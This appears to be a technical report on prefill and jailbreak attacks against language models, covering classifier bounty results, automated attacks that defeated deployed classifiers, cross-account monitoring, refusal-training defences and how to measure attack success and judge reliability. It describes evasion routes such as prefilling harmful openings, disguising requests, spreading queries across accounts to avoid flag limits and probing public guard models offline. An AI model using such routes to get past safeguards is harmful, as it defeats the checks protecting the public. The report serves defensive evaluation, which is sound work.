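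In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found jailbreaks for every system it examined. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have evidently made these attacks much slower, at least in the areas they guard most closely, but not impossible.

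A successful attack can also reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues used harmless graduate-level science questions to test two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

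### Could the testers prefill replies?

Testers could probably have used prefill, since all the guarded models came out before Anthropic withdrew it, but neither paper confirms this. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the test version of the API accepted an unfinished assistant message. Sharma and colleagues surveyed their testers and list techniques including role-play, encodings and gradual escalation, but not prefill. Because the results don't separate prefill from other attacks, nobody can derive a success rate for prefill from them.

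They do contain some indirect evidence. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers, so even a fully compliant model gave nothing harmful. Refusal training stopped only about an eighth of the remaining successes, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. A prefill that disabled refusal training would therefore have removed little of the protection on these prompts.

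This suggests that the bounty results may hold up reasonably well when attackers can prefill. Prefilling may help attackers more with plainly worded requests, since refusal training stops many more of those, but classifiers also recognise them most easily.

A prefill can affect the classifier as well as the model. Mangaokar and colleagues found in 2024 that text at the start of a reply can mislead a guard model that reads it. Their result doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers would be misled in the same way, but a test of prefill attacks has to measure the classifier's miss rate rather than assume it stays the same.

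### Automated attacks and patterns across queries

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that automated search has also defeated deployed classifiers, though it generated very many flagged queries. The search produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, using about 660,000 queries and $330, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using about 800,000 queries and $210.

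The attack on Anthropic's system targeted the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, four days before the final system's shadow deployment began. Davies and colleagues don't otherwise identify the version, so their result doesn't show that the final system would fail in the same way.

Anthropic confirmed that AISI's attack was the first fully automated one it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers without inside access, and that it would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. AISI notes that the attack took months of research, whereas the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time and fewer queries. That is a fair description of the classifiers' purpose, but a finished tool can be much easier to use than to invent. AISI therefore withheld the code and some details. Even with AISI's help, a researcher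 at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack on its input classifier that had succeeded without starting from human-written jailbreaks. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack.

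The episode also shows that the number of queries is a poor guide to what an attack costs. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is a rate of 0.0015 per thousand, less than a third of the rate that human testers achieved against Anthropic's final system. Counting vulnerabilities per query therefore makes the system under automated attack look more robust, even though a program can send 660,000 queries for the price of a few hours of a tester's time.

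The method that keeps such an attack inexpensive also makes it easy to notice. AISI concluded that improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough, and recommended that companies also monitor batches of traffic for suspicious patterns across interactions.

A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose a provider reviews any account with ten flags in its last 1,000 queries. At a flag rate of 0.05%, an ordinary account would average half a flag per 1,000 queries. If flags were independent, its chance of getting ten in 1,000 queries would be less than one in a billion. An attacker who triggered a flag on every second query would reach ten after about 20 queries.

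In practice, flags are not independent, because some users' legitimate work repeatedly triggers them. The chemical-weapons classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. A chemist asking similar questions would reach ten flags after about 40 questions. Newer classifiers may do better, but a provider that banned accounts automatically would still ban some of its most legitimate scientific users first, so the flags are better used to start a review.

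Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. If half of 660,000 queries led to a flag and the provider closed each account at ten flags, the attacker would need about 33,000 accounts. Opening that many would be difficult, and a provider that compared queries across accounts could notice similarities long before the attacker had used them all. A provider that accepts prefills could compare those too, since prefills generated from a template are likely to share a recognisable pattern.

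Monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on new questions immediately, so someone who obtains one may trigger very few flags. The provider then has to find the jailbreak by other means and retrain the classifier on it. Sharma and colleagues expect classifiers to need this kind of rapid patching anyway.

If the classifiers are public, an attacker can search for weaknesses on their own computer, where the provider sees no flags. A company that protects its service with a public guard model therefore can't count on seeing the attempts that came before a successful attack. The STACK paper showed that attackers can defeat layered pipelines built from open models, even when each layer blocks many attacks on its own.

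## Do blocking prefill and training the model to resist it remove the need for a classifier?

Blocking prefill stops one attack on a hosted model, and training can make a model much more likely to refuse after a prefill. Neither removes the need for a classifier, because attackers can still get harmful answers through the prompt alone. Users who download a model's weights can still use prefill and can undo the training.

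### Where customers can still prefill a reply

Anthropic's newer models return an error for a prefill, but its API reference still lists three models from the generation before that change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retires on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, while Haiku 4.5 has no listed retirement date.

Under the exception for carrying over partial text after a refusal, the customer has five minutes to send back a code that came with the refusal, from the same organisation and with the same request. The code permits only one prefill. The carried-over text comes from the first model, so the customer can influence it only through the prompt.

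Some other hosts, including DeepSeek and Groq, have accepted prefills. If several companies host the same open model, an attacker can use the least restrictive host. A tester can check whether an interface really continues a prefill by prefilling half of a harmless sentence and seeing whether the model finishes it.

The passage in Anthropic's reference that describes the error doesn't give a reason for withdrawing prefill. Security is an obvious reason, but there could also be a technical one, since prefill fits badly with some newer features. Even the exception for retries is unavailable when the customer has set an output format or forced the model to use a particular tool.

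### Should providers remove it?

Customers need prefill less than they used to for controlling the format of a reply, which is the usual argument for keeping it. Anthropic's API now lets them supply a schema, a formal description of the JSON the model should return, instead of starting the reply with a curly bracket. A schema helps less when a customer wants the model to resume an interrupted essay or stay in character.

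Research is a better reason to keep prefill available, because prefilling a harmful start is the most direct way to measure how likely a model is to stop and refuse. Once a provider blocks prefill, outside researchers can't easily check whether the model's refusals depend only on the first few tokens of its response. The provider could mostly solve this by allowing prefill only for vetted researchers.

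Blocking prefill takes little compute and is reliable, because the server only has to check who wrote the last message. Unlike a classifier, the server doesn't have to judge whether anything is harmful. Blocking also deprives attackers of an effective method, at least on the older models that Li and colleagues tested, where asking in the prompt for a particular opening worked much less well than prefilling it.

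Removing prefill therefore looks worthwhile for a hosted model with ordinary customers. It takes away an attack method that needs almost no skill, though legitimate users lose some convenience.

### What removal leaves open

A customer of Anthropic's API can still invent earlier assistant messages, because the standard interface requires the customer to send the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, with every request. A single request can contain up to 100,000 messages. Anthropic considers invented messages less powerful than a prefill, probably because the model still starts its own reply.

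A provider could close this gap by storing the conversation on its own servers. Anthropic already offers an option in which the customer sends only the new message and a reference to the previous response. Requiring this would stop customers from inventing the model's side of the conversation, as long as the first request could contain only a user message. But it would also break software that edits or shortens old conversations for legitimate reasons.

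Attacks through the prompt are a bigger problem. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested five open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Without an attack, the models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of 200 harmful requests. Under FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of the request, the rate rose to 61% for Qwen2.5-14B and 82% for Gemma2-9B. Blocking prefill would not have stopped this attack, because it changes only the request and not the start of the reply.

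Even without such attacks, a provider that blocked prefill and ran no classifier would depend entirely on the model's refusals.

### Training on refusals that begin partway through a reply

Qi and colleagues' remedy for shallow refusal training is to add examples of recovery to the training data. Their method takes a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, cuts the answer off after $k$ tokens, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. The loss on each example is

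$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_M(r \mid x, h_{1:k}).$$

This loss rewards the model only for breaking off and refusing after someone else has written the harmful words. It doesn't reward the model for writing them, because they appear only in the text the model is conditioned on. The method therefore makes a harmful continuation less likely after a prefill.

It is hard to teach this without making the model too ready to refuse. When Coalson and Hong used the method as a baseline for their own, Llama3-8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts that sound dangerous fell from 98% to 26%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of ten, fell from 6.4 to 3.8. Results this poor may depend on the particular training run, but they show that a developer can't assume the method will leave the model as useful as before.

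### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's own method addresses a different weakness. In the models they examined, removing a single direction from the activations was often enough to stop refusals, and all six of their attacks weakened that direction. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. To make a model's refusals work this way, they train it in ten rounds, each with three steps:

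1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the activations at every layer and token. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, an activation $h$ becomes $h - QQ^\top h$.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while those directions are missing. At the same time, keep its predictions on 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

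Each round forces the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't rely on the directions already found. On Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison version, where each round of training removed only the latest direction, the rate rose to 97%.

The next table compares this method with training on late refusals. Attack success is the average over six attacks that work through the prompt, and the last three columns give the percentage of 50 safe XSTest prompts that the model answered.

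| Model | Attack success, original | Late refusals | Fail-closed | Safe prompts answered, original | Late refusals | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 30 | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 98 | 26 | 92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 98 | 40 | 88 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 98 | 96 |

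Fail-closed training gave a lower attack success rate than late-refusal training on every model and usually reduced the model's usefulness less. The average MT-Bench score was 6.6 for the original models, 6.3 after fail-closed training and 4.9 after late-refusal training. The comparison on safe prompts is a little unfair, however, because fail-closed training included 200 other prompts from XSTest. Late-refusal training also seems not to have worked on Gemma2-9B, where FlipAttack's success rate and the model's compliance with safe prompts didn't change.

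The six attacks don't include prefill, which Coalson and Hong treat as an additional attack. Fail-closed training will probably help less against prefill, for two reasons. The refusals in its training data start at the first token, so the model isn't trained to refuse after an affirmative opening. Kwon's experiments also suggest that a prefill mostly outweighs the tendency to refuse instead of suppressing it. Extra refusal directions are a good defense against suppression, but they may not be strong enough to outweigh a harmful context.

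### Training the model to ignore the opening

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a manipulation. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to prefill attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. For each harmful request, they recorded the original model's prediction for the first token of an ordinary reply, $P_0(\cdot \mid x)$. They then trained a copy of the model to make that same prediction at every point along the prefill, by minimising

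$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:i})\big),$$

where $\hat{y}_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of the prefill and $P_\theta$ is the model in training. If the original model would start its reply with a refusal 98% of the time, the trained model should still be about 98% likely to start one after three or four words of agreement. A small additional loss on ordinary refusals stops the model from drifting towards complying everywhere.

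The measure of success is the prefill attack rate, which counts only the compliance that the prefill adds:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x).$$

The training prefills applied the 23 strategies of Struppek and colleagues to ClearHarm requests. Gautam and colleagues tested on 50 request-prefill pairs built from AdvBench. The table also includes two methods designed to match the model's internal state instead of its predictions.

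| What training matches | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 52% | 36% |
| Activations | 50% | 80% |
| Attention patterns | 46% | 36% |
| Predicted tokens | 0% | 0% |

The internal methods failed because they compare the two versions at the request's tokens, which a prefill can't affect, so the training had almost nothing to correct. Matching the predictions works because it operates at the positions the prefill affects.

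The cost in general ability was small. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

A PAR of zero does not mean that the model refused every harmful request. A model that complied with 30% of them would also have a PAR of zero if it complied equally often with and without the prefill. The test also included only 50 attacks, and even if none had worked, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

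### Training on many different openings

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines resistance to prefill with resistance to abliteration. Abliteration edits the model's weights, usually by finding the direction in which average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ, and removing it. INSEP trains the model so that activations for the two kinds of request overlap along that direction, which leaves an attacker very little to remove.

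A model could achieve this overlap by forgetting how to refuse, so three further losses constrain it. The first preserves the model's own refusals of harmful requests, and the second its answers to harmless ones. The third trains it to refuse after an affirmative opening, using the same idea as Qi and colleagues. At each step, every harmful request gets a new opening drawn at random from a list of 86, so the model can't just memorise one phrase.

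Brugere and colleagues tested eight models with two kinds of openings that weren't on the training list. One was a phrase of acceptance, and the other presented the request as a document heading. A classifier scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1. The average score under prefill fell from 0.339 to 0.036 after INSEP training.

INSEP changes several things at once, so most of its benefit could come from something other than the openings. To isolate the openings' effect, the team retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the third loss. They also added that loss to ReFAT, an older method that trains a model to keep refusing when a refusal direction is missing.

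| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score under prefill |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.101 |
| INSEP without the openings | 0.062 |
| INSEP with the openings | 0.022 |
| ReFAT without the openings | 0.532 |
| ReFAT with the openings | 0.199 |
| ART | 0.302 |

Training on openings cut the harm score by more than 60% in both INSEP and ReFAT. But ReFAT had made the model so much easier to prefill that, even after this cut, it was still twice as vulnerable as the original. ART, another defence against abliteration, also trains on harmful prefixes, yet its harm score was three times the original model's. So a developer can't assume that a model resists prefill because its training data included prefills, since other parts of the training can weaken that resistance.

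INSEP usually did little harm to normal use. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of harmless test prompts after training, compared with 5.1% before, and its MMLU score barely changed. But Phi-4 refused about 22% of them after INSEP training, which would be a serious problem in a general assistant. Some competing defences did far worse. LAT, which trains the model while disturbing its activations, reduced harm under prefill almost to zero on average, but Llama-3.2-1B trained with it refused about 87% of harmless prompts.

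### Does resistance carry over to new openings?

There is fairly good evidence that training a model to resist prefill carries over to new openings of a similar kind. Both INSEP and the method from Gautam and colleagues worked on openings or pairs that hadn't appeared in training. You would expect this if the model learns to refuse at later positions rather than to recognise particular phrases.

Training on other kinds of attack seems to transfer less well to prefill attacks. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B only on jailbreaks in the prompt, the success rate of prefill attacks on ClearHarm requests fell from 52% to 34%. This improvement was useful but much smaller than the one they got by training on prefills directly.

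A harder test would let the attacker see how the trained model behaves and choose openings accordingly. Struppek and colleagues' tailored openings worked much better on Qwen3-Next Thinking than their best general strategy. A developer who tests only a fixed set of unseen openings could miss a gap like that, because openings that are new to the model aren't necessarily designed to defeat it.

Another concern is that Brugere and colleagues train on short openings that express agreement, while an attacker can prefill a long, detailed passage that has already begun the harmful answer. Kwon's results suggest that refusal is much harder to restore after such a passage. Qi and colleagues' method comes closer to this case because it uses the start of an actual harmful answer.

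The openings in the INSEP test may also have been rather weak. The original Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of only 0.101, whereas Kwon's three-word prefill stopped a model of the same family and size from refusing 76% of requests. The two studies used different requests and measures, but the gap is large enough to make the INSEP test look easy.

A model trained to resist harmful openings might also disregard legitimate prefill, such as an opening that a customer wrote to control tone or format. These studies measured usefulness on ordinary prompts, so their scores don't show whether this happens. The question matters most to providers that still offer prefill, which also have the most to gain from the training.

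### Hosted and downloaded models

On a hosted model, blocking prefill and training against it work well together. The block stops customers from writing the opening of the model's answer, and the training still helps if a prompt gets the model to start a harmful answer by itself. Training also gives some protection if a software bug lets a prefill through.

Enough attacks still succeed after these defenses that a classifier is needed. After fail-closed training, Coalson and Hong's six attacks succeeded an average of 4.6% of the time on Gemma2-9B, but FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time, and an attacker would use that one. A classifier that checks the reply provides a separate chance to stop the harmful answer, whichever attack produced it.

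The provider can also retrain a classifier when somebody finds a new attack, without changing the model that customers use. Retraining the model risks the side effects described above, such as Llama3-8B refusing most safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

When the user downloads the weights, training matters more because it is the only safeguard that comes with the model. It can stop someone who only edits the start of the reply, and INSEP also makes the usual form of abliteration much less effective. But the user can still fine-tune the model. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the other six defences did much better, with scores between 0.705 and 0.790.

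## How should resistance to these attacks be measured?

A good test sends the same harmful requests to the same system under each combination of conditions, with and without a prefill and with and without the classifiers. Adding the prefill shows how much the system was relying on refusal training. Adding the classifiers shows how much they stop once that training has failed. A single success rate for the whole system can't separate these effects.

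Before sending the first attack, the tester has to settle seven things, in roughly this order:

1. A set of clearly harmful requests.
2. A family of prefills, with several variants of each kind.
3. A baseline without prefills that gets the same number of attempts.
4. The full system as customers use it, with all its filters and settings.
5. A judge to decide which replies are harmful, and a way to check the judge.
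6. A set of harmless requests.
7. A classifier threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate on the harmless requests and stays the same during the attacks.

### Requests, prefills and baselines

A test isn't valid if its requests only sound harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Under OpenAI's rules, one of the ten requests about politics was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Including harmless requests makes a model look unsafe when it answers them and a classifier look accurate when it blocks them.

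Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, tried to avoid this by including only unambiguously harmful requests. They found that harmful answers were harder to elicit on ClearHarm than on older benchmarks such as StrongREJECT. That isn't true of every model. When Struppek and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 405B each request 115 times without a prefill, it gave harmful answers to 67% of ClearHarm requests and 29% of StrongREJECT requests.

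A classifier test also needs harmful requests with less obvious wording. An input classifier catches plainly worded harmful requests most easily, so a test that used only those would overstate how well the classifier works.

The prefills should include some that express general agreement, some that name the subject of the request, and some tailored to the model under test. The last two kinds matter most, because Struppek and colleagues found general agreement to be one of the weaker strategies. A few unrelated prefills are useful as a control, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

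The baseline must get as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 replies per request to choose from, while another succeeded on 31% with one reply per request.

They also sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. But it does show that a prefill attack given 50 attempts per request can look powerful because of the number of attempts alone.

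### Running the full system

The tester should first check that the interface continues a prefill, and then send the attacks the way a customer would, because even a classifier that performs perfectly on saved transcripts can miss attacks if the live software sends it the wrong text. Cunningham and colleagues found during their tests that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system from end to end.

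For every attempt, evaluators should log what stopped the reply (the input classifier, the model or the output classifier) and how much text the user had already received. The amount matters with a streaming classifier, because if it flags the last of 900 tokens, the user already has nearly the whole answer. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed saved attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate the success rate. The judge should therefore score the text that reached the user, even if the classifier later stopped the reply.

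The tester must also hold the false positive rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On live traffic, both the original pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier refused a smaller share. A threshold gives a known rate only on the data used to set it, so a report should also include the rate on live traffic if the company has measured it.

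The harmless set must also be large. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless requests, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Most of the set should be ordinary conversations. Classifiers flag difficult but legitimate science questions far more often, so the rate for those should be reported separately. If the provider accepts prefills, the set also needs harmless prefills. Without them, a classifier could stop every prefill attack by flagging every prefill and still have no false positives in the test.

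### What the judge should read

The judge should read the original request and the text the system generated, and it should not attribute the attacker's words to the model. Struppek and colleagues ensured this by hiding the prefill from both of their judges. The policy they gave one judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, treats a reply as a violation if it contains any usable harmful content, even if there is a refusal before or after it, so a visible prefill could have made a reply count as a violation even when the model went on to refuse.

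A judge that reads the prefill along with the model's continuation can count a refusal as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker prefills a sentence that names a dangerous ingredient and describes the first step, and the model then refuses. The judge finds harmful content followed by a refusal and has to call it a violation, even though the attacker wrote all of the harmful content. A judge that reads only the continuation would record a refusal.

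Hiding the prefill can also cause the judge to miss harmful continuations, as it can with an output classifier. To catch these cases, a tester can run the judge a second time with the prefill included and marked as the attacker's text, instruct it to score only the continuation, and read the replies where the two scores differ. The classifier under test should still receive the prefill, because it is meant to detect harmful text regardless of who wrote it.

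Judges that put too much weight on how a reply ends can misjudge late refusals. A model may write out harmful instructions and then apologise, but the user can ignore the apology. Rules that search for refusal phrases, like the ones Kwon used, count such a reply as safe and count gibberish as a successful attack. More capable judges make similar mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often counted a characteristic safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful.

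The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful when the model agrees to help but gives no instructions. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard to score each harmful reply's helpfulness out of five, then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. A reply that agrees to help but contains no instructions counts as a violation, but scores only 0.2. They required a score of at least 0.8 to count an attack as successful, a level the policy describes as detailed instructions that are highly likely to work. The judge that Gautam and colleagues used for their prefill attacks returns only "refused" or "complied", so it can't distinguish agreeing to help from giving instructions.

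Struppek and colleagues' second judge, Qwen3Guard, gives only a yes or no, which they score as 1 or 0. They report the lower of the two judges' scores for each reply, so an attack counts as successful only if both judges rate it a success. The next table shows how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B on StrongREJECT, measured as the percentage of requests for which at least one of 115 attempts succeeded.

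| Judge | No prefill | With prefills | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.7 | 91.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 96.2 | 99.7 | 3.5 |
| Lower of the two scores | 29.1 | 90.7 | 61.7 |

Two judges scored the same replies. The first judge's scores showed that prefilling made a fairly safe model unsafe, while the second's showed that the model was already unsafe and prefilling hardly mattered. Taking the lower score removes successes that only one judge counts, but it also loses any real success that either judge misses. It can still overstate the true rate if both judges count the same failed attacks as successes.

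### How far to trust a judge

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models prompted to act as judges had precision from 0.81 to 0.94, but recall from 0.06 to 0.65.

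On any set of replies, the reported success rate is the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. On these replies, the trained classifier's reported rate was therefore about 1.17 times the true rate, while the least sensitive chat model's was at most 0.07 times. Gao recommends correcting reported rates for precision. That works well for the trained classifier, but the least sensitive chat model's corrected rate would still be only 6% of the true rate, so a report should also correct for recall.

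A judge can also favour one system over another. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the judge's recall, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}] = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rate is nevertheless 46% for the first system, where $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, and 60% for the second, where $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$.

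The same could happen when a tester compares replies with and without prefills. A continuation that starts mid-sentence looks different from an ordinary answer, so the judge's error rates may differ too. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each system and each kind of attack.

The formula also shows why a judge's estimates are less accurate for strong safeguards. Suppose an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The judge would then report a success rate of about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, and roughly 92% of the replies it flagged would be harmless. But a strong safeguard leaves few flagged replies, so people with the right expertise can read all of them.

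Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, so the judge has up to 10,000 chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack looked the most successful before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the least successful afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

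The paper's main finding is that the judges did little better than chance, but the sample was unusual. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, then balanced the sample so that half really were harmful. A judge that flagged every reply would have scored exactly 50%. The result shows that these judges are poor at correcting another judge's false alarms. It doesn't show that they would do this badly on a mixture of ordinary refusals and harmful answers, or how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

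### When the judge resembles the safeguard

The safeguard itself is the worst choice of judge. Suppose a provider uses a guard model as its output classifier, and a tester uses the same model with the same threshold to judge the replies that get through. Unless the judge receives different text, it will pass every one of these replies, because the classifier already has. The test would then report an attack success rate of zero, no matter how many harmful answers reached the user.

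A related guard model is a better judge, but it can have much the same problem. If the safeguard misses 10% of harmful replies and an unrelated judge recognises 90% of those, the reported attack success rate is 9%. A judge from the same family as the safeguard, or trained on similar data, might recognise only 20% of the missed replies. The reported rate would then be 2%, making the system look more than four times as safe.

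Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with people. On replies that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. Adding a third guard model to two similar ones may therefore only make the same error look better supported.

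Struppek and colleagues could use guard models as judges because they ran no filter around the models they attacked. If a provider used Qwen3Guard as a filter and then repeated their test with the same judges, requiring both to agree, the measured success rate would fall almost to zero because the filter would already have blocked nearly every response that Qwen3Guard would judge harmful.

Rubrics like those Cunningham and colleagues used reduce the overlap, because a grader that checks for particular facts is less likely to share a classifier's mistakes about what sounds dangerous. But the grader is still a language model and could miss the same disguised wording as the classifier, so people also need to review a sample of the replies it marks as harmless.

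### One strategy or any strategy

The best-strategy rate and the any-strategy rate answer different questions. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one variant of strategy $a$ works on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set of requests $R$ and a set of strategies $A$, Struppek and colleagues define

$$\text{best} = \max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a), \qquad \text{any} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a \in A} S(r,a).$$

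The table shows an invented test with five requests and three strategies. Each strategy has five variants, so the tester also sends each request 15 times without a prefill. Each number is a count of successful attempts.

| Request | Strategy A (of 5) | Strategy B (of 5) | Strategy C (of 5) | No prefill (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
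| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests with a success | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strategy A works on three of the five requests, so the best-strategy rate is 60%. Each request succeeds with at least one strategy, so the any-strategy rate is 100%. Only 12 of the 75 prefilled attempts succeeded, so the per-attempt rate is 16%. All three figures are correct, but reporting only one could make the system look very weak or fairly strong.

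The baseline needs to be calculated the same way. Without a prefill, one request in five got a harmful answer within 15 attempts, so prefilling raised the any-strategy rate by 80 percentage points. For the best-strategy rate, the tester splits the 15 baseline attempts into three groups of five and uses the group with the highest success rate. That rate is 20% here, so prefilling raised the best-strategy rate by 40 percentage points.

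The best-strategy rate is more relevant to universal jailbreaks, because it measures how often a single method succeeds across requests. The any-strategy rate matters more when a single answer would do serious damage. Picking the best strategy and reporting its success rate on the same requests slightly overstates that rate, because luck partly determines which strategy scores highest. Choosing the strategy on half of the requests and reporting its rate on the other half removes this bias.

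### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$, this is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average success rate in it can give badly wrong answers. Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed on 2% of attempts. In the first system, every request has a 2% chance of success per attempt. In the second, a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance and the rest never succeed. After 50 attempts per request, the attacker would have harmful answers to about 64% of requests from the first system and 10% from the second.

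Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they changed how randomly Llama 2 models chose their words. At most settings, about 20% of single replies counted as successes. But more randomness spread those successes over more requests, so a larger share of requests had at least one success in 49 attempts.

Attempts also depend on each other. An input classifier usually gives identical text an identical score, so a blocked request will stay blocked if the attacker resends it unchanged. The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success in this case, but underestimates it when the attacker learns from each failure and improves the next attempt. It is safest to measure the success rate directly at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, rather than calculate one rate from another.

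### How little rare events prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is just under 1%. The test can't rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate an attacker with a few hundred attempts would probably succeed. In general, if none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without a success.

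Those attempts are rarely independent. A tester might reach 300 by sending 30 requests with 10 similar prefills each. If the results for the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, the $n$ attempts are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $m$ is the number of attempts per request. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to more than 5%.

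Small differences are also meaningless when the test is small. Gautam and colleagues evaluated their defences on 50 attacks, so each attack changes the rate by two percentage points. The untrained Llama model's prefill attack rate of 52% and the 50% rate after matching activations differ by a single attack.

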